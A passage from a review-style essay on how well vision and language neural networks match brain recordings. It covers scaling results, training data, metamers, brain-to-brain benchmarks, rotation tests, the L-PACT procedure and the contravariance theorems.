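Schrimpf and coworkers later set up Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models by how well they predict such recordings, and the comparison of 43 language models used the same approach. Vision models that were better at recognizing objects also tended to predict the recordings better, which suggested that object recognition had shaped the visual system. The argument for language was similar, with next-word prediction in place of object recognition.

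### Do more accurate models still match better?

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks on recordings from the IT cortex of two monkeys and found that higher accuracy at recognizing images no longer went with better predictions of neural responses. Among the best-matching networks, those that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, predicted the neurons less well. One network with 84.9% accuracy predicted them no better than another with 74.3%. These results suggest that engineers can't keep producing better models of visual cortex simply by improving computer vision.

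Two years later, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, described the same reversal on three benchmarks. On the Brain-Score recordings, networks predicted IT better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the neural variance. Above that accuracy, their scores fell. A 2023 network was more accurate than people but predicted IT about as well as one from 2019.

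Both comparisons used networks that other people had already trained and that differ in many ways at once, so it's hard to say what made the newer ones worse. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, instead trained over 600 networks themselves, varying the size of the network and the number of images. They found that the match with the brain levels off but doesn't fall. They fitted one curve to the neural scores and another to a behavioural score, which measures how closely a network's confusions between objects resemble those of people and monkeys:

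neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

Here C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, and a score of 1 is the highest the data allow. The neural curve never gets above 0.48. The behavioural curve approaches 1, which Gokce and Schrimpf take to mean that larger models could eventually match human object recognition. But its exponent is so small that halving the remaining gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation (2^(1/0.06)).

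Both groups agree that greater accuracy has stopped improving the match with the brain. They disagree about whether it now makes the match worse, perhaps because they tested different ranges of models. Gokce and Schrimpf trained mostly on collections of one or two million labelled photos, while many of the networks behind the reported decline were trained on far more. Either way, the 2014 argument is now much weaker, because although object recognition may have shaped the visual system, a network can get much better at it without becoming any more like IT.

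### What the networks are shown

In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 vision models, grouped into sets whose members differed mainly in one respect. Models with very different architectures predicted brain responses similarly well. The variety of images a model had trained on, which the researchers call its visual diet, made the most consistent difference. Many models also scored about equally well despite clearly different internal representations, and the researchers suspect that the standard methods for linking models to brains are too flexible.

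Models that learned in very different ways can also predict brain responses to video about equally well. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested 47 models on fMRI from ten people watching three-second clips. They called a model "effectively equivalent" to the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval, and most brain regions had several such models. The top group included a model that learned to predict hidden parts of videos, one that learned to match pictures with captions, and one that learned to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. The researchers could tell some of these models apart by how each one's match varied across brain regions. But because models that learned so differently scored about equally well, a good score for a new model is weak evidence of how it works.

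In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, and compared them with fMRI from eight people and MEG from four. Training raised the average correlation with fMRI voxels from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Model size mattered much less, since a network with 1.1 billion parameters scored 0.107 and one with 21 million scored 0.096.

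To isolate the effect of the training images, they trained three copies of the same network on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photos, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. All three matched the brain better after training, so even training on pictures of cells helps a network predict how people respond to a photo of a street. The copy trained on ordinary photos matched best, in both V1 and the prefrontal cortex.

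Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary photos resemble what people see all their lives. However, the participants also looked at ordinary photos in the scanner, so the networks trained on satellite and cell images had to process an unfamiliar kind of picture. They might have done worse for that reason even if what people had seen over their lives made no difference. Scanning people while they look at satellite images would help to separate the two explanations.

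Gokce and Schrimpf's networks show a similar pattern. Networks trained only on photos of places matched brain responses less well than comparable networks trained on more general image collections, and training on handwritten digits hardly improved the match. Adding images improved the match more than adding parameters did.

Raugel and colleagues also tracked how well the network matched the brain during training, which bears on whether networks and people learn alike. The network matched early visual areas first and prefrontal areas much later. Across regions, the time at which the match reached half its final value correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1 and at 0.88 with how much the region grows between infancy and adulthood. They propose that such networks might help explain how children's vision develops.

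All the recordings came from adults, so they can't show whether children learn in the same order as the network. Raugel and colleagues say that it will take data from infants and children to find out when these correspondences arise in people. Even if the order is the same, a network and a child could be learning from each image in entirely different ways. Complex features are built out of simple ones, so almost any layered system would learn edges before objects.

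If training images matter more than design, the match may come from regularities in images that most networks learn. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) tested this by looking for dimensions, or patterns of activity, that recur across networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that recurred most widely best matched human fMRI data. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

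This is good evidence that the match comes mainly from shared input statistics. But the number may be so small partly because of the recordings. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) found that fMRI responses in early and intermediate visual areas contain only a small set of reproducible dimensions. The brain may well share other dimensions with some networks and not others, but fMRI can't show this if it can't measure those dimensions reliably.

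### Predicting responses to pictures from words

In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used fMRI data from eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photos. Each photo had captions written by five other people. The researchers ran the captions through MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and averaged the five embeddings for each photo. They used this average to predict participants' brain responses to the photo, which the model never received.

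The embeddings predicted activity across the higher visual areas with an accuracy close to the level of agreement between participants' brain responses. Given new sentences, such as "Man with a beard smiling at the camera" and "A view of a beautiful landscape", the encoding model correctly predicted which areas respond more to people and which respond more to places. The researchers also predicted an embedding from a person's brain activity and looked up the nearest match among 3.1 million captions, which was often a good description of the photo.

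The full captions predicted activity in the higher visual areas better than a list of the objects in the photo, the caption's nouns or verbs alone, or the average of separate embeddings for each word. The words together therefore carry information that they don't carry separately. But word order hardly mattered. When Doerig and colleagues scrambled the captions, producing strings like "road a dirt car driving is a on", the embeddings still correlated at 0.91 with those of the original captions and matched the brain about as well. This suggests that the model's resemblance to visual cortex doesn't depend on its grasp of grammar.

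Doerig and colleagues then trained networks to look at a photo and produce the embedding of its caption. These matched the brain better than identical networks trained on the same photos to name the objects in them. They also outperformed 13 well-known vision models, with one near-tie in one part of the visual system, although they had trained on only 48,000 images and some of the others on hundreds of millions. (The embeddings themselves came from a model that had read an enormous amount of text, so the comparison isn't quite as lopsided as it sounds.)

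One interpretation of these results is that the visual cortex and the language model use a shared format for meaning. Doerig and colleagues think the brain may convert visual input into a code like the language model's. They point out that such a code would be useful if hearing also fed into it, since other parts of the brain could then easily combine information from both senses.

The other reading is that both systems have learned the same regularities of scenes. Photos of kitchens tend to contain stoves, and sentences about kitchens tend to mention them. A system that learns these associations from either source will represent a kitchen with a stove as more like a kitchen with a fridge than like a beach. Doerig and colleagues also accept this reading, and suggest that the embeddings work because they reflect the statistical regularities of the world. Both readings could be true, since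 shared regularities could produce a shared format. But the second explains the results with fewer assumptions, and it gives no reason to expect the two systems to be alike in other ways.

Even if the language model and the visual cortex represented information in the same format, that would not show that they compute it in the same way. The visual cortex computes its response from light on the retina, whereas the language model computes its embedding from words. The model didn't have to work out "a person walking a dog" from a pattern of light, because a person had already done that. This is a clear case of two systems that carry similar information but compute it differently.

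The language model's success in predicting brain responses may also be partly due to the people who wrote the captions. Five people looked at each photo and wrote down what seemed important, so human perception had already selected the information the model received. MPNet had also been trained further, partly on captions from the same collection, to give similar embeddings to different descriptions of one scene.

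Doerig and colleagues also note that the participants, who had to say whether they had seen each photo before, may have silently described the photos to themselves to help them remember. If so, some of the brain activity would be a response to words. The researchers suggest testing the captions on recordings from monkeys next, which would rule this out.

### Texture, shape and background

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that networks may often predict brain responses well because texture and shape go together in natural images. Suppose a network recognizes cats by their fur and a person recognizes them by their outline. In ordinary photos, things with the outline of a cat nearly always have fur, so a regression can use the network's fur units to predict the neurons that respond to the outline. Bowers, Malhotra and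 colleagues think a model of human object recognition should at least account for the main findings of psychology, and that current networks account for almost none of them.

Holding out images for testing doesn't solve this problem. As *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* points out, researchers often take the training and test images from the same domain, such as photos of natural objects, so the link between fur and outline holds in both. Breaking the link would take an artificial image, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

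*Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with fMRI responses to real and artificial objects. For real objects, some networks fully captured the representations in lower visual areas, but none did so in higher ones. For artificial objects, the networks didn't fully capture the representations in either. The same brain areas process both kinds of object, so a network that worked as those areas do should have captured the representations of both. The weaker match for artificial objects is what we would expect if part of the match for real ones depended on correlations that hold only among familiar things.

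Linsley and Serre's group compared the parts of an image that people and neural networks use to recognize objects. They mapped the parts people use through an online game called ClickMe, in which players highlight what matters for recognizing the object. For each network, they mapped the pixels its decision was most sensitive to. The network that best matched people captured about half of the variance in the human maps. It had gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. More accurate networks matched people much less well because they relied more on features such as background textures and watermarks.

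This is hard to reconcile with Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that behaviour becomes more human-like with scale, unless networks can make the same mistakes as people while relying on different parts of the picture. They probably can, just as two people might both mistake a wolf for a husky, one because of its face and the other because of the snow behind it.

Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree with Bowers and colleagues that networks often rely on different strategies from people, and add that the problem gets worse as networks grow. But they think better data and learning algorithms can fix it. Linsley and colleagues had already tried one such fix, the neural harmonizer, which penalizes a network during training when it relies on different pixels from those that ClickMe players highlighted. In all three sets of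 recordings, six networks trained this way predicted the responses of the monkeys' IT neurons significantly better than the best of the other networks did.

Since the match improved when the researchers changed what the networks rely on, the mismatch seems to come more from training than from the networks' design. But each monkey saw only 14 images, which the researchers showed at many positions to get thousands of data points, and the recordings came from areas that respond especially to faces. The improvement may be smaller for other images and other parts of IT.

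In their reply to commentators, Bowers and colleagues agree that deep networks will be important for modelling human vision. The dispute is mainly about whether a high brain score shows that today's networks already model it well.

### Images that only the model recognizes

Each of those tests started from a guess about how networks differ from people, such as texture, background or unfamiliar objects. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found a way to look for differences without guessing. In the study of human vision, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same, such as two mixtures of light that people see as the same yellow. A model metamer is the equivalent for a network, and the researchers made them as follows:

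1. Run a photo, say of a dog, through the network and record the activations at one layer.
2. Start from an image of random noise and run that through the same network.
3. Adjust the noise image's pixels, leaving the network unchanged, so as to reduce the difference between the two sets of activations, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖. Here f gives the layer's activations, x is the photo and x′ is the adjusted image.
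4. Repeat until the activations are nearly identical and the network gives both images the same label.
5. Ask people which of 16 kinds of object the new image shows.

If the network ignored only the differences that people also ignore, people would still see a dog. For early layers, they usually did. For late layers, people's answers were close to chance in all ten standard networks tested, and many of the images looked like noise. At the time, three of these networks were among the top four on a benchmark for predicting neural responses. Networks that learned without labels did no better, and neither did two trained to rely less on texture, so the problem isn't only the one that Bowers and colleagues describe. Two speech recognition networks failed in the same way, and people couldn't recognize the resulting sounds as words.

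Metamers also show a limit of encoding models, which have access only to a layer's activations. If a photo of a dog and a patch of apparent noise produce the same activations, the encoding model has to predict the same brain response to both. Feather and colleagues didn't scan anyone looking at metamers, but activity in IT presumably differs when a person sees a dog in one image and noise in the other. So an encoding model can predict responses to photos very well and still be badly wrong about images unlike any photo.

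This may be why Feather and colleagues, who compared 26 vision networks, found no significant correlation between a network's Brain-Score results and how often people recognized its metamers. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognize, though still harder than real photos.

A network's metamers are usually as puzzling to other networks as they are to people, so each network seems to have quirks that the task doesn't require. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to cancel out these quirks by adjusting one image to suit several networks in turn. The late-layer metamers became recognizable with four convolutional networks, but not with four transformers. The images were judged by other networks rather than by people, although Feather and colleagues had found that the two usually agree.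 The result with convolutional networks fits Chen and Bonner's finding, because what several networks share again seems closer to human vision than what is particular to one.

People may have quirks too. If someone could make metamers for one person's brain, perhaps nobody else would recognize those either, and the test would show nothing special about networks. Feather and colleagues can't rule this out, because making a metamer requires full access to the system's inner workings. But they argue that changes to training and design greatly reduced the quirks in networks, so a system can recognize objects without them. Researchers have since begun to look for human metamers in other ways, and *MAME* describes a method that uses people's perceptual judgements to guide the search.

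## Whether models match brains as well as brains match each other

Brains differ from person to person, so part of the mismatch between a model and one person's brain may be no larger than the mismatch between two people's brains. A noise ceiling estimated from repeated scans of one person doesn't account for this. It is the score a perfect model of that person would get, and another human brain wouldn't reach it either. A model that scores 60% of such a ceiling could be a poor model of human brains, or it could match that person's brain as well as anyone else's brain does.

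### A Turing test for brain activity

Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence was whether people could tell a machine's behaviour from a human's. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, apply the same idea to what happens inside the system. (NeuroAI is the field that uses AI systems as models of the brain.) They propose that a model of a whole brain should behave as people do, and that its activity should also match each person's brain as closely as people's brains match each other. Checking the activity takes four steps:

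1. Choose a measure of similarity, such as an RSA score, and compute it for every pair of people or animals.
2. Compute the same measure between the model and each of them.
3. Compare the two sets of scores with a statistical test that doesn't assume any particular distribution.
4. Pass the model if the test finds no significant difference and the model isn't systematically further from the brains than they are from one another.

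Models of vision score higher against this standard than against the noise ceiling. They reach about 90% of the brain-to-brain level on standard recordings from monkeys' IT cortex, and nearly that in mouse visual cortex. Feather and colleagues conclude that these datasets leave models little room to improve and that researchers need harder ones. Models still fall short of the brain-to-brain level for hearing, language and predicting how physical scenes will unfold.

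Judging models by how well brains match each other doesn't correct a flawed score, though. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated their ceiling from other participants' recordings, but GPT-2 XL's near-perfect score against that ceiling on the passages still depended on shuffled train-test splits.

Small datasets also make the test easier to pass, because a model passes when the researchers fail to find a difference. Suppose they record from three monkeys and use a measure that gives the same result in both directions, so they get three distances between monkeys and three between the model and a monkey. Even if the model is further from every monkey than any two monkeys are from each other, a rank-sum test on three values against three can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.1. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the comparison of averages in step 4 would stop the model from passing.

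A model can match a person better than another person does, even if it is no more humanlike than that other person. Suppose each person's response has a part that everyone shares, with variance s, and a part peculiar to that person, with variance q. Two people then correlate at s / (s + q), while a model that captures only the shared part correlates with each of them at √(s / (s + q)). If the two parts have equal variance, the people correlate at 0.50 and the model correlates with each of them at 0.71. The model scores higher because it has no individual part of its own to lower the correlation. Feather and colleagues compare this to the wisdom of crowds. They also recommend correcting both sets of scores for noise in the recordings, which has a similar effect because a model's activations have none.

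How well people's brains match each other indicates how well a system with the brain's mechanism would score, since people presumably understand sentences by much the same mechanism. The Bayesian argument for a shared mechanism needed that number. But the argument also depends on how often a system with a different mechanism would score as well, which was the main point of disagreement, and comparing brains with each other doesn't show that. Lowering that rate takes a stricter measure or more requirements.

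### How flexible the comparison should be

The strictest measure of similarity would pair each unit in the model with one neuron in the brain. Even two human brains would fail this test, because the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ between people by a factor of two. But a very flexible regression may match a brain area to almost anything.

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) define the inter-animal transform class as the smallest set of functions that maps responses from one subject to another as accurately as possible. They propose that researchers use exactly those functions to compare a model with a brain.

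They first looked for this set in a simulated population, made of copies of one vision network that they had trained from different random starting points. Linear regression predicted one copy's units from another's only moderately well. The reason was the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its total input before passing on the result. The copies' inputs to this curve were almost linearly related, but the outputs weren't. So the researchers undid the curve f in one copy, applied a linear map W, and put the curve back:

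predicted output = f(W · f⁻¹(output of the other copy)).

This "zippering" map predicted the other copy much better than plain regression did. It was also more specific, meaning better at matching a layer to the same layer in another copy and not to a different layer. They measured specificity as

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average dissimilarity between a layer and the same layer in other copies, and b is its average dissimilarity to all the other layers. Some invented numbers show why a stricter map isn't always more specific:

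| Type of map | Dissimilarity to the same layer (a) | Dissimilarity to other layers (b) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| About right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Too flexible | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.67 |

The strict map distinguishes different layers, but it also fails to identify matching layers as the same. In the simulation, a strict method that matches individual units was worse than linear regression at both prediction and specificity. A seven-layer network used as the map predicted about as well as zippering but was less specific. Many researchers had assumed that better prediction required less specificity, and these results are a counterexample.

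The results on real brains are less consistent. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of zippering again predicted best. In fMRI from people looking at photos, ordinary ridge regression did best at both prediction and specificity, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of individual neurons' activation functions. The fMRI result gives some support to linear encoding models, because it suggests that human brains need about as much flexibility as ridge regression allows to match each other.

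The method also requires predicting in both directions, so that a model scores lower for representing things that the brain doesn't. Thobani and colleagues compared ordinary vision networks with topographic ones, whose training encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons often do. The two types predicted the brain almost equally well, but the brain predicted the topographic networks clearly better than the ordinary ones.

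Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse direction has a weakness too. If researchers record only some of the neurons, the model will seem to contain extra information that the unrecorded neurons may carry. Thobani and colleagues also tested only a handful of maps, so they can't be sure they have found the smallest adequate set. Their specificity measure tests whether a map distinguishes brain areas, but a map that distinguishes V1 from V4 might still not distinguish V4 from a system that gets V4's results in another way.

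### Relations between regions

Höfling and colleagues tested whether their 47 vision models matched the brains of the ten people who watched short videos as well as those brains matched each other. With linear prediction, the best models reached or passed the level at which one viewer predicts another in almost every visual region. But viewers predicted each other poorly. Judging from the raw and normalized scores, one viewer's responses in V1 explained only about a sixth of the variance in another's. With RSA, the models fell short of the brain-to-brain level, and the top model overall reached between 30% and 86% of it, depending on the region.

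They also computed a higher benchmark by averaging nine viewers and comparing the average with the tenth. The average predicts better for the same reason that a model with no quirks does. In the example with equal shared and individual parts, the average would correlate with the tenth viewer at 0.67, compared with 0.50 for a single viewer.

Many models were still too close to separate, so the researchers added a requirement. V1 in one person resembles V1 in another, but it also resembles V2 to some extent, and regions further along less. Höfling and colleagues call this list of similarities the region's alignment pattern, and they think that a good model of V1 should reproduce it. Two invented models show the idea:

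| Similarity to another person's | V1 | V2 | V4 | MT | Correlation with the pattern of a human V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human V1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.62 |

An ordinary benchmark for V1 would give both models a score of 0.6. But Model B matches MT, an area that responds to motion, better than it matches V1, so it can't be doing only what V1 does.

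Across the ten viewers, each region's pattern was stable from person to person and different from the other regions' patterns. No model matched these patterns as well as the viewers matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn to predict hidden parts of videos, had the best scores overall but matched the patterns especially poorly for most regions. Höfling and colleagues found that few models were near the top on both score and pattern for most regions.

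This is good evidence that a network layer can linearly predict a brain region at the human level without being equivalent to it. It's weaker evidence that the network lacks the region's computation. One layer may hold information that the brain spreads over several regions. It would then match both V1 and V4, even if it computed the V1 part just as V1 does. Part of the human pattern may also come from things that no vision model contains, such as viewers' eye movements. Höfling and colleagues distinguish a tool for predicting brain activity, for which ordinary scores may be enough, from a model of how the region computes.

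### Rotating a language model

Testing whether individual units behave alike requires a measure that distinguishes this from similarity in geometry. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* reports such a test on 12 language models, using the recordings of people reading passages. For each voxel in the language network, the researchers found the model unit that correlated with it best, then checked the correlation on held-out passages. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the model's activity.

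Rotating the units lowered their average match with the voxels from 0.065 to 0.054 in the experiment with 384 sentences, and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another with 243. Rotation leaves the geometry unchanged, so the match should have stayed the same if a model's units were an arbitrary choice of axes.

These drops are small, but all 12 models showed them in both experiments. If rotation were as likely to help as to hurt and the models were independent, all 12 would move in the same direction about once in 2,000 tries (2 × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.0005). The real probability is higher, because four of the models are sizes of GPT-2 and all 12 were compared using data from the same nine people and sentences. But the same decline appeared when the researchers compared language models with each other, and when they looked for units that track properties such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Some tuning of individual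 units therefore seems to recur across systems, beyond what their shared geometry requires.

Fully shared tuning would produce a much larger drop after a random rotation. If a model had 1,000 independent units and one behaved exactly like a given voxel, the rotation would reduce the best match from 1 to about 0.1, because it would spread that unit over all 1,000 new ones. Real units are far from independent, so they would lose less, but drops of 17% and 27% suggest that most of the agreement is in the geometry.

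The researchers also searched for the rotation that makes the units match the voxels best. They compared all three versions on every voxel in the language network, including less reliable ones, which lowers all the scores:

| Experiment | Random rotation | The model's own units | Best rotation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

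The model's own units fall about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one. Earlier work found that the original units in sensory cortex and vision networks were much closer to the best rotation. One possible reason for the difference is that a language model has to use the same units for grammar, word meaning and much else.

All these correlations are tiny, partly because single voxels are noisy. Even among the more reliable voxels in the main analysis, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at 0.089 and 0.131. For someone scanned three times, the highest correlation a model could reach is therefore roughly 0.48 and 0.56, and the best single unit in a model reaches about 14% of that ceiling. The result is also somewhat fragile. It depends on matching units whether the correlation is positive or negative. When the researchers required a positive correlation,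 the drop in the smaller experiment became marginal, which they attribute to an oddity in the late layers of GPT-2 XL.

Nobody has yet compared the language models' score of 0.065 with the agreement between people. That would require matching each voxel in one person's language network to the best single voxel in someone else's. Thobani and colleagues found that matching individual voxels across people predicted visual responses poorly, which suggests that people wouldn't score well either. A voxel contains many neurons, and its boundaries depend on how the person lay in the scanner. If people scored only 0.07, for example, the models' 0.065 would look much more impressive.

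In pairs of models trained from different random starting points, the advantage of the original units over rotated ones grew mostly late in training, after about 60 billion tokens, whereas brain scores in the earlier study of Pythia models had peaked at around 8 billion. (*Contravariance Theory* includes a theorem about when separately trained networks should end up with matching units, but it doesn't cover the part of a language model where these researchers found the effect.)

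### Four requirements at once

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) combines several such requirements in a procedure called L-PACT. A model has to predict the brain better than simple features of the stimulus do, and better than the best of a set of controls, such as the model's own features shifted in time. It has to reproduce the brain's pattern of relations between regions. Removing a specific kind of information from the model, such as how surprising each word is, has to harm its prediction of the matching brain signals more than its prediction of other signals. The model also has to come close enough to the reliability of the brain recordings. Each requirement counts as 1 if met and 0 if not, and the decision is the product of these values and two further factors, for beating the controls and for replicating across recordings, so a high score on one requirement can't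 make up for missing another.

None of the six language models met even one requirement on any of three datasets, although looser criteria would have credited them with many successes:

| Requirement | A looser criterion | Successes by the looser criterion | Successes in L-PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Correlation above zero | 35 of 138 | 0 |
| Relations between regions | Pattern similarity above zero | 1,224 of 2,304 | 0 |
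| Removing information | Prediction gets worse | 2,710 of 4,320 | 0 |
| Closeness to the brain's reliability | At least 25% of it, before subtracting controls | 809 of 2,304 | 0 |

Jia concludes that prediction scores aren't enough to establish alignment. This is logically right, and the reanalyses of the older language studies support it, but the zeros are much less informative as a measurement of these models.

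The first row is the main reason for doubt. Only a quarter of the correlations were above zero, whereas about half would have been by chance if the models had predicted nothing. In the analysis that removed information, the intact models' average scores on the three datasets were 0.021, −0.014 and almost zero. Removing information raised the highest of these scores to 0.055. Other groups have predicted recordings of people listening to podcasts and stories well above chance, including with small models. So the processing of these recordings, or the small amount of data left after it, probably hid a match that other groups have detected.

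The data and models are also limited. Of the 146 final decisions, 134 come from one MEG dataset. After all the checks, each dataset has only one independent unit of data for comparing the models with the controls, so Jia's confidence intervals for these comparisons have zero width. The podcast recordings provide results for only one model, DistilGPT-2. None of the six models has more than 2 billion parameters.

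Jia checked that L-PACT can return a positive result by planting an artificial signal in simulated data, and the signal met all four requirements. But its correlation with the simulated brain was 0.99, so the check shows only that L-PACT can detect a nearly perfect match. Real effects in this field are far smaller. In the MEG data, the loudness of the speech, which certainly drives the auditory cortex, predicted the recordings with a score of only 0.027 and beat the best control by 0.0034.

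Jia also ran the test with brain data in place of the model's. On one dataset, the pattern of relations between regions in one run passed when compared with another run. On the podcast data, one listener's pattern did not pass overall when compared with another's. A language model that resembled a listener exactly as much as another listener does would therefore meet Feather and colleagues' standard but fail this part of L-PACT.

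A modest effect would probably fail at least one of the four requirements. The prediction requirement is that a model must beat the best of eight controls. If all the scores have independent noise of the same size, the best control scores on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the controls' true level, so a model whose real advantage is 1.4 standard deviations beats it only about half the time. If a truly brain-like model had a 60% chance of meeting each of the four requirements, and the chances were independent, it would meet all four about 13% of the time. Some of the controls also contain real information about language. A model given the words in shuffled order still has information about what they mean, and much of the match between models and brains seems to come from information about individual words.

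When Jia relaxed the rule and compared each model with the average of the three best controls, 25 of 414 prediction comparisons and 435 of 2,304 pattern comparisons succeeded, but still no model met every requirement. Jia describes the procedure as deliberately conservative and says the result isn't a verdict on language models in general. A more useful check would be to plant signals of many strengths, including some as weak as a correlation of 0.05, and report how often L-PACT finds them. Without that check, it's reasonable to treat the zeros as a failure to detect a match, not as evidence that none exists.

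### What a pass would establish

These tests bear on different claims about similarity, and a pass on one doesn't carry over to the next.

| Test | What a pass supports | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction at the brain-to-brain level | Model and brain carry much of the same information | Some vision models pass; language models don't yet |
| RSA at the brain-to-brain level | Their geometry is as similar as two people's | The vision models in Höfling and colleagues' study fall short |
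| Prediction in both directions | Neither carries much that the other lacks, in what researchers recorded | Separates vision models that one-way prediction doesn't |
| Alignment patterns | A layer has the same relations to other regions as the brain area does | All 47 vision models fall short |
| Rotation | Some individual units are tuned alike | A small effect in all 12 language models |
| L-PACT | Shared information that also depends on specific features of language | No language model passes, but the test may be too insensitive |

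None of the tests shows that a model and a brain use the same mechanism. The clockwork and digital clocks described earlier would easily pass most of them, even though their mechanisms differ and only the clockwork one needs winding.

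## Why different networks might reach the same solution

If measurements can't show that a model and a brain share a mechanism, theory might. The two clocks differ inside because there are many ways to keep time. But if only one mechanism could do a certain job, we would know that anything doing the job contained that mechanism, without having to look inside. Some researchers think that recognizing objects and understanding language come close to being such jobs.

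### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, so the more alike any two of them are likely to be. They call this the contravariance principle. They define one task as harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second. In their example, many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photos into 1,000 kinds of object. Monkeys and people recognize objects in natural scenes very well, so a network that can do this too is more likely to resemble their visual system than one that can only tell the two shapes apart.

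Cao and Yamins describe the principle as a tautology, because extra requirements can only rule systems out. But the remaining systems need not be alike. Take the task of adding up the whole numbers from 1 to n. If n never exceeds 10, a stored list of ten answers works, as does a program that adds the numbers one at a time or one that computes n(n + 1)/2. If n can be any number, the list fails, but the two programs still work and have no more in common than before. Ruling out the slower one requires a time limit. Cao and Yamins similarly expect their approach to work best when a network is only just big enough for its task.

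Brains and computers face different limits. Brains have to grow from a single cell and run on very little energy, and a species may use one of several possible solutions because its ancestors did. In that case, there's no particular reason to expect a network that does the same task to resemble the brain. Cao and Yamins therefore offer the principle as a heuristic. They think object recognition is hard enough for it to apply, partly because many attempts to build systems that do it failed, and partly because evolution and computer vision reached similar solutions independently. But the designers of convolutional networks took some of their ideas from studies of the visual cortex, so the two weren't entirely independent.

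### When matching layers force matching units

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi turn the principle into theorems. In the networks they study, each unit adds up the previous layer's outputs with certain weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Yamins and Nayebi compare two networks, A and B, at the point just before the activation function, and distinguish two kinds of match:

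- **Weak alignment:** an affine map (weighted sums plus constants) turns A's values into B's for every input in the task, without losing any information. This is an ideal version of what a linear encoding model tests.
- **Strong alignment:** each unit in one network is a copy of a single unit in the other, multiplied by a constant.

A single layer can easily have weak alignment without strong alignment. Suppose A has two units with values p and q, while B's units have the values p + q and p − q, as in the earlier example of word length and commonness. The mismatch between individual units shows up after ReLU. Here is what happens when q stays at 3 and p rises from −1 to 1:

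| p | A's units after ReLU | B's units after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 and 3 | 2 and 0 |
| 0 | 0 and 3 | 3 and 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 4 and 0 |

B's output changes in equal steps, while A's stays constant and then changes, because ReLU puts a kink in it at p = 0. An affine map always turns equal steps into equal steps, so no affine map can turn B's output into A's. If A's next layer gives the unit with the kink a nonzero weight, the kink carries over, and the two networks don't match at the next layer either.

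The weak-strong equivalence theorem runs this argument in reverse. If A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then each kink in A must have a counterpart in B. This requires a unit in B that crosses zero exactly when A's unit does, which makes it a copy up to scale. The argument only covers "used" units, meaning that the task's inputs push the unit both above and below zero and that the next layer gives it some weight. Let m be the smallest number of used units in the layer with which a network of this design can do the task to a given standard, and let d be the layer's width, the number of units it has. Then

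share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m/d.

If a layer has 8 units and the task requires at least 6, at least 75% of the units must match. If the task requires only 2, the minimum is 25%. If the layer has 80 units and the task still requires 6, the minimum falls to 7.5%, even though the task is no easier. More units will match if network A uses more than the task requires.

Nobody knows m for a task like predicting text. Yamins and Nayebi guess that m/d is often moderate or high, because language models keep predicting better as they get bigger, which suggests that they use the extra units. They propose measuring m by narrowing or pruning layers until performance suffers.

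They also proved a version for networks that match only approximately. It subtracts from m/d a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch. The penalty depends on a constant that they proved to be positive but didn't calculate, so nobody can yet work out what share of units must match when a model reaches, for example, half the noise ceiling. The theorem therefore can't explain why individual units in language models and brains agreed only slightly.

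### From the last layer back to the first

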